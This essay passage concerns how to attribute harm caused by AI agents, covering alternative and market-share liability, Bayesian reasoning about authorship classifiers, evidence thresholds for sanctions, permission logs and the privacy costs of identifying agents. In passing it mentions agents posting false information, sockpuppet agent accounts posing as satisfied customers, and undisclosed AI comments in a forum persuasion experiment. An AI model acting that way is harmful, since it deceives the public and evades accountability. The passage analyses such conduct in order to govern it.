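Courts already have ways to deal with harm by an unidentified member of a group. The simplest case is a group with one employer. If any of fifty identical subagents could have posted the false time, there is a 2% chance that any particular one did, which is far too low to blame it. But if all fifty worked for the ferry company, the one that posted it was certainly the company's agent.

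The harder cases involve different owners. In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court made each hunter responsible unless he could prove that the shot wasn't his, a rule called alternative liability. People who act together on a harmful plan can also be jointly liable, so the victim can recover the full amount from any of them.

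California's highest court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* in 1980. Many companies had made the same drug, and a woman harmed by it could not tell which had made the pills her mother took. The court allowed her to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

These rules would apply to agents differently depending on who controlled them and how carefully:

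| Who might have posted the false time | Likely approach |
|---|---|
| One of several agents with the same owner | Hold the owner responsible without identifying the agent |
| Agents of two owners who carried out a shared plan | Hold both owners jointly liable |
| Agents of two owners, both careless | Make each owner prove that its agent didn't do it |
| Agents of two owners, only one careless | Require evidence of which agent did it |

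The last row shows why alternative liability can't replace attribution. Both hunters had been careless, but an owner who has taken reasonable precautions should not have to pay just because its agent uses the same model as someone else's. Dividing the damages by number of agents, as a rough version of market-share liability, would also require a reliable count of the agents.

When a DNA test could not tell which of two identical twins in Brazil was a child's father, and neither admitted it, a court ordered both to pay child support. Arbel and colleagues mention the case in a footnote to their story of Anna and Betty. An A-corp would build in group liability for AIs from the start, because each of its AIs would put the same assets at risk when it acted.

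Some harms have no single culprit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that failures can arise from interactions between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. It distinguishes systems governed by one organisation, systems in which several organisations have agreed on rules, and open environments with no central authority. Where organisations have an agreement, it can settle in advance who pays for a joint failure. In an open environment, two agents may each behave reasonably and still cause harm together, and a rule that imposes liability only for carelessness then leaves the victim without compensation.

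### Why accuracy is not the probability of guilt

Suppose a platform's classifier finds that the false post matches one agent's earlier writing. In tests, the classifier matched 90% of posts to their true author and wrongly matched 2% of posts by other agents. These rates measure how often a match occurs when the author is already known, so the platform can't conclude from them that the agent is 90% or 98% likely to have written the post.

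The strength of the match is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of a match if this agent wrote the post / chance of a match if another agent wrote it

The likelihood ratio here is 0.90/0.02, or 45. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the odds that the agent was the author before the match is considered. With 100 equally likely candidates, those odds are 1 to 99. After the match they are 45 to 99, a probability of 31%.

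| Equally likely candidates | Probability before the match | Probability after the match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 98% |
| 10 | 10% | 83% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.4% |

This is the same base-rate problem that produces so many false links in a search of every pair of accounts. So it matters how investigators found a suspect. An agent that already had access to the timetable is a much better suspect than one found by searching the whole platform.

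A likelihood ratio also depends on who else might have taken the action. The 2% figure came from a mixture of other agents. Against a copy with the same model and context, the ratio would be 1. An expert witness who reports the strength of a match should therefore state which alternative the ratio assumes.

When pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios can be multiplied. If the post's timing were ten times as likely under this agent as under another, the combined ratio would be 450, and the probability among 100 candidates would rise to 82%. However, style and timing are often not independent among AI agents, and multiplying their ratios then counts some of the evidence twice.

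The risk of key theft limits how strongly a digital signature can show that an agent acted. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a thief used the agent's key, the signature's likelihood ratio is only about 1,000, even though forging a good signature by guessing is practically impossible.

### Matching the evidence to the consequence

How sure an investigator needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If acting against the owner of an innocent agent does harm *C*, and failing to act against the owner of a guilty agent does harm *L*, acting is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is above *C*/(*C* + *L*). The threshold is 20% for a warning that, if mistaken, does a quarter as much harm as missing a real offender, and 90% for a permanent ban that, if mistaken, does nine times as much.

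The type of evidence matters as well as the probability, because different consequences fall on different targets. The following would be a reasonable scale:

| Consequence | What someone needs to show | Evidence that could be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or request for an explanation | The account may be involved | One match in style or timing |
| Temporary suspension | Harm is probably continuing through the account | The platform's record of which key made the posts |
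| Permanent ban on an operator | The operator controls the accounts and is responsible for the conduct | Payment or registration records, activity logs and a chance to reply |
| Withdrawal of a model | The fault recurs in new instances and under different prompts | Repeated trials, with other models for comparison |
| Civil judgment against a company | The company is probably liable under the relevant law | Preserved logs, delegation records and testimony about how they work |
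| Criminal conviction of a person | That person's guilt, beyond reasonable doubt | Evidence of what the person did and, where the offence requires it, knew or intended |

A platform can justify temporarily suspending an account even if someone may have stolen its key, because the suspension also stops the thief. Fining the account's owner requires better evidence, since the owner may also be a victim.

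To decide whether to withdraw a model, the vendor needs to know whether the model is at fault, not which instance caused the harm. Suppose it gives the harbour's notice to 200 new Claude instances with the contractor's prompt, and 30 misread it. If only 2 of 200 misread it with a plain prompt, the contractor should change its prompt, and withdrawing Claude would harm thousands of unrelated customers. If 29 misread it with the plain prompt, the model is probably at fault.

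Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not, often expressed as a probability above 50%, but they don't simply apply that number. Suppose thirty indistinguishable agents belong to one contractor and twenty to another. If one of the fifty caused harm, there is a 60% chance that it was the first contractor's. Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether this statistic alone should be enough, because the first contractor would lose every case of this kind, including the 40% in which its agents didn't cause the harm. A log showing which agent acted avoids that problem.

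Neely advises businesses to make such records before an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. Neely also describes a demonstration of AI Passport, a product from the software company ServiceNow, in which an agent could approve refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, and software outside the model blocked one for $40. Such a record shows what the agent was allowed to do and what happened when it tried to do more.

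### The privacy case against identifying every agent

Good records of what agents do also show what people want. Flanagan points out that browsing data might show that someone visited several airline websites. An agent's instructions could show that the person needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, has a limited budget and is going to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. Someone who could link that agent's activity to that of the user's other agents would learn much more.

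A service can check an agent's authority without learning whose agent it is. For example, a shop may only need to know that the agent is authorized to spend $100. Arbel and colleagues compare an A-corp's credential to a payment card: the merchant sees that the card is valid, but the bank discloses the customer's identity only if a legal process compels it to.

This hides the person's name but doesn't stop services from linking their records. Arbel and colleagues want an A-corp to present its unique number in every interaction. If a pharmacy, an airline and a recruitment site compared their records, they could see that the same A-corp had visited all three, and one delivery address might be enough to identify its owner. Flanagan is concerned about this kind of tracking across services.

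Giving each service a different number for the same agent would make such comparisons harder. A central registry would still connect the numbers, so it would need strict limits on who could search it and good protection against theft. Moltbook has already exposed a database containing the email addresses of agents' owners. Separate numbers would also hide sockpuppets from ordinary users and researchers, who would need the registry's help to discover that twenty accounts posing as satisfied ferry passengers were agents with one owner.

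Identification requirements could instead depend on risk. Arbel and colleagues suggest a lighter version of their scheme that covers areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Neely considers an ordinary chat log sufficient for an agent that summarises a document or books a meeting. This approach would exempt most everyday uses, but many low-risk agents can still cause harm together. Each comment in the r/changemyview experiment looked like an ordinary forum post, and a rule limited to high-risk areas might not have required any of the accounts that posted them to identify their operator.
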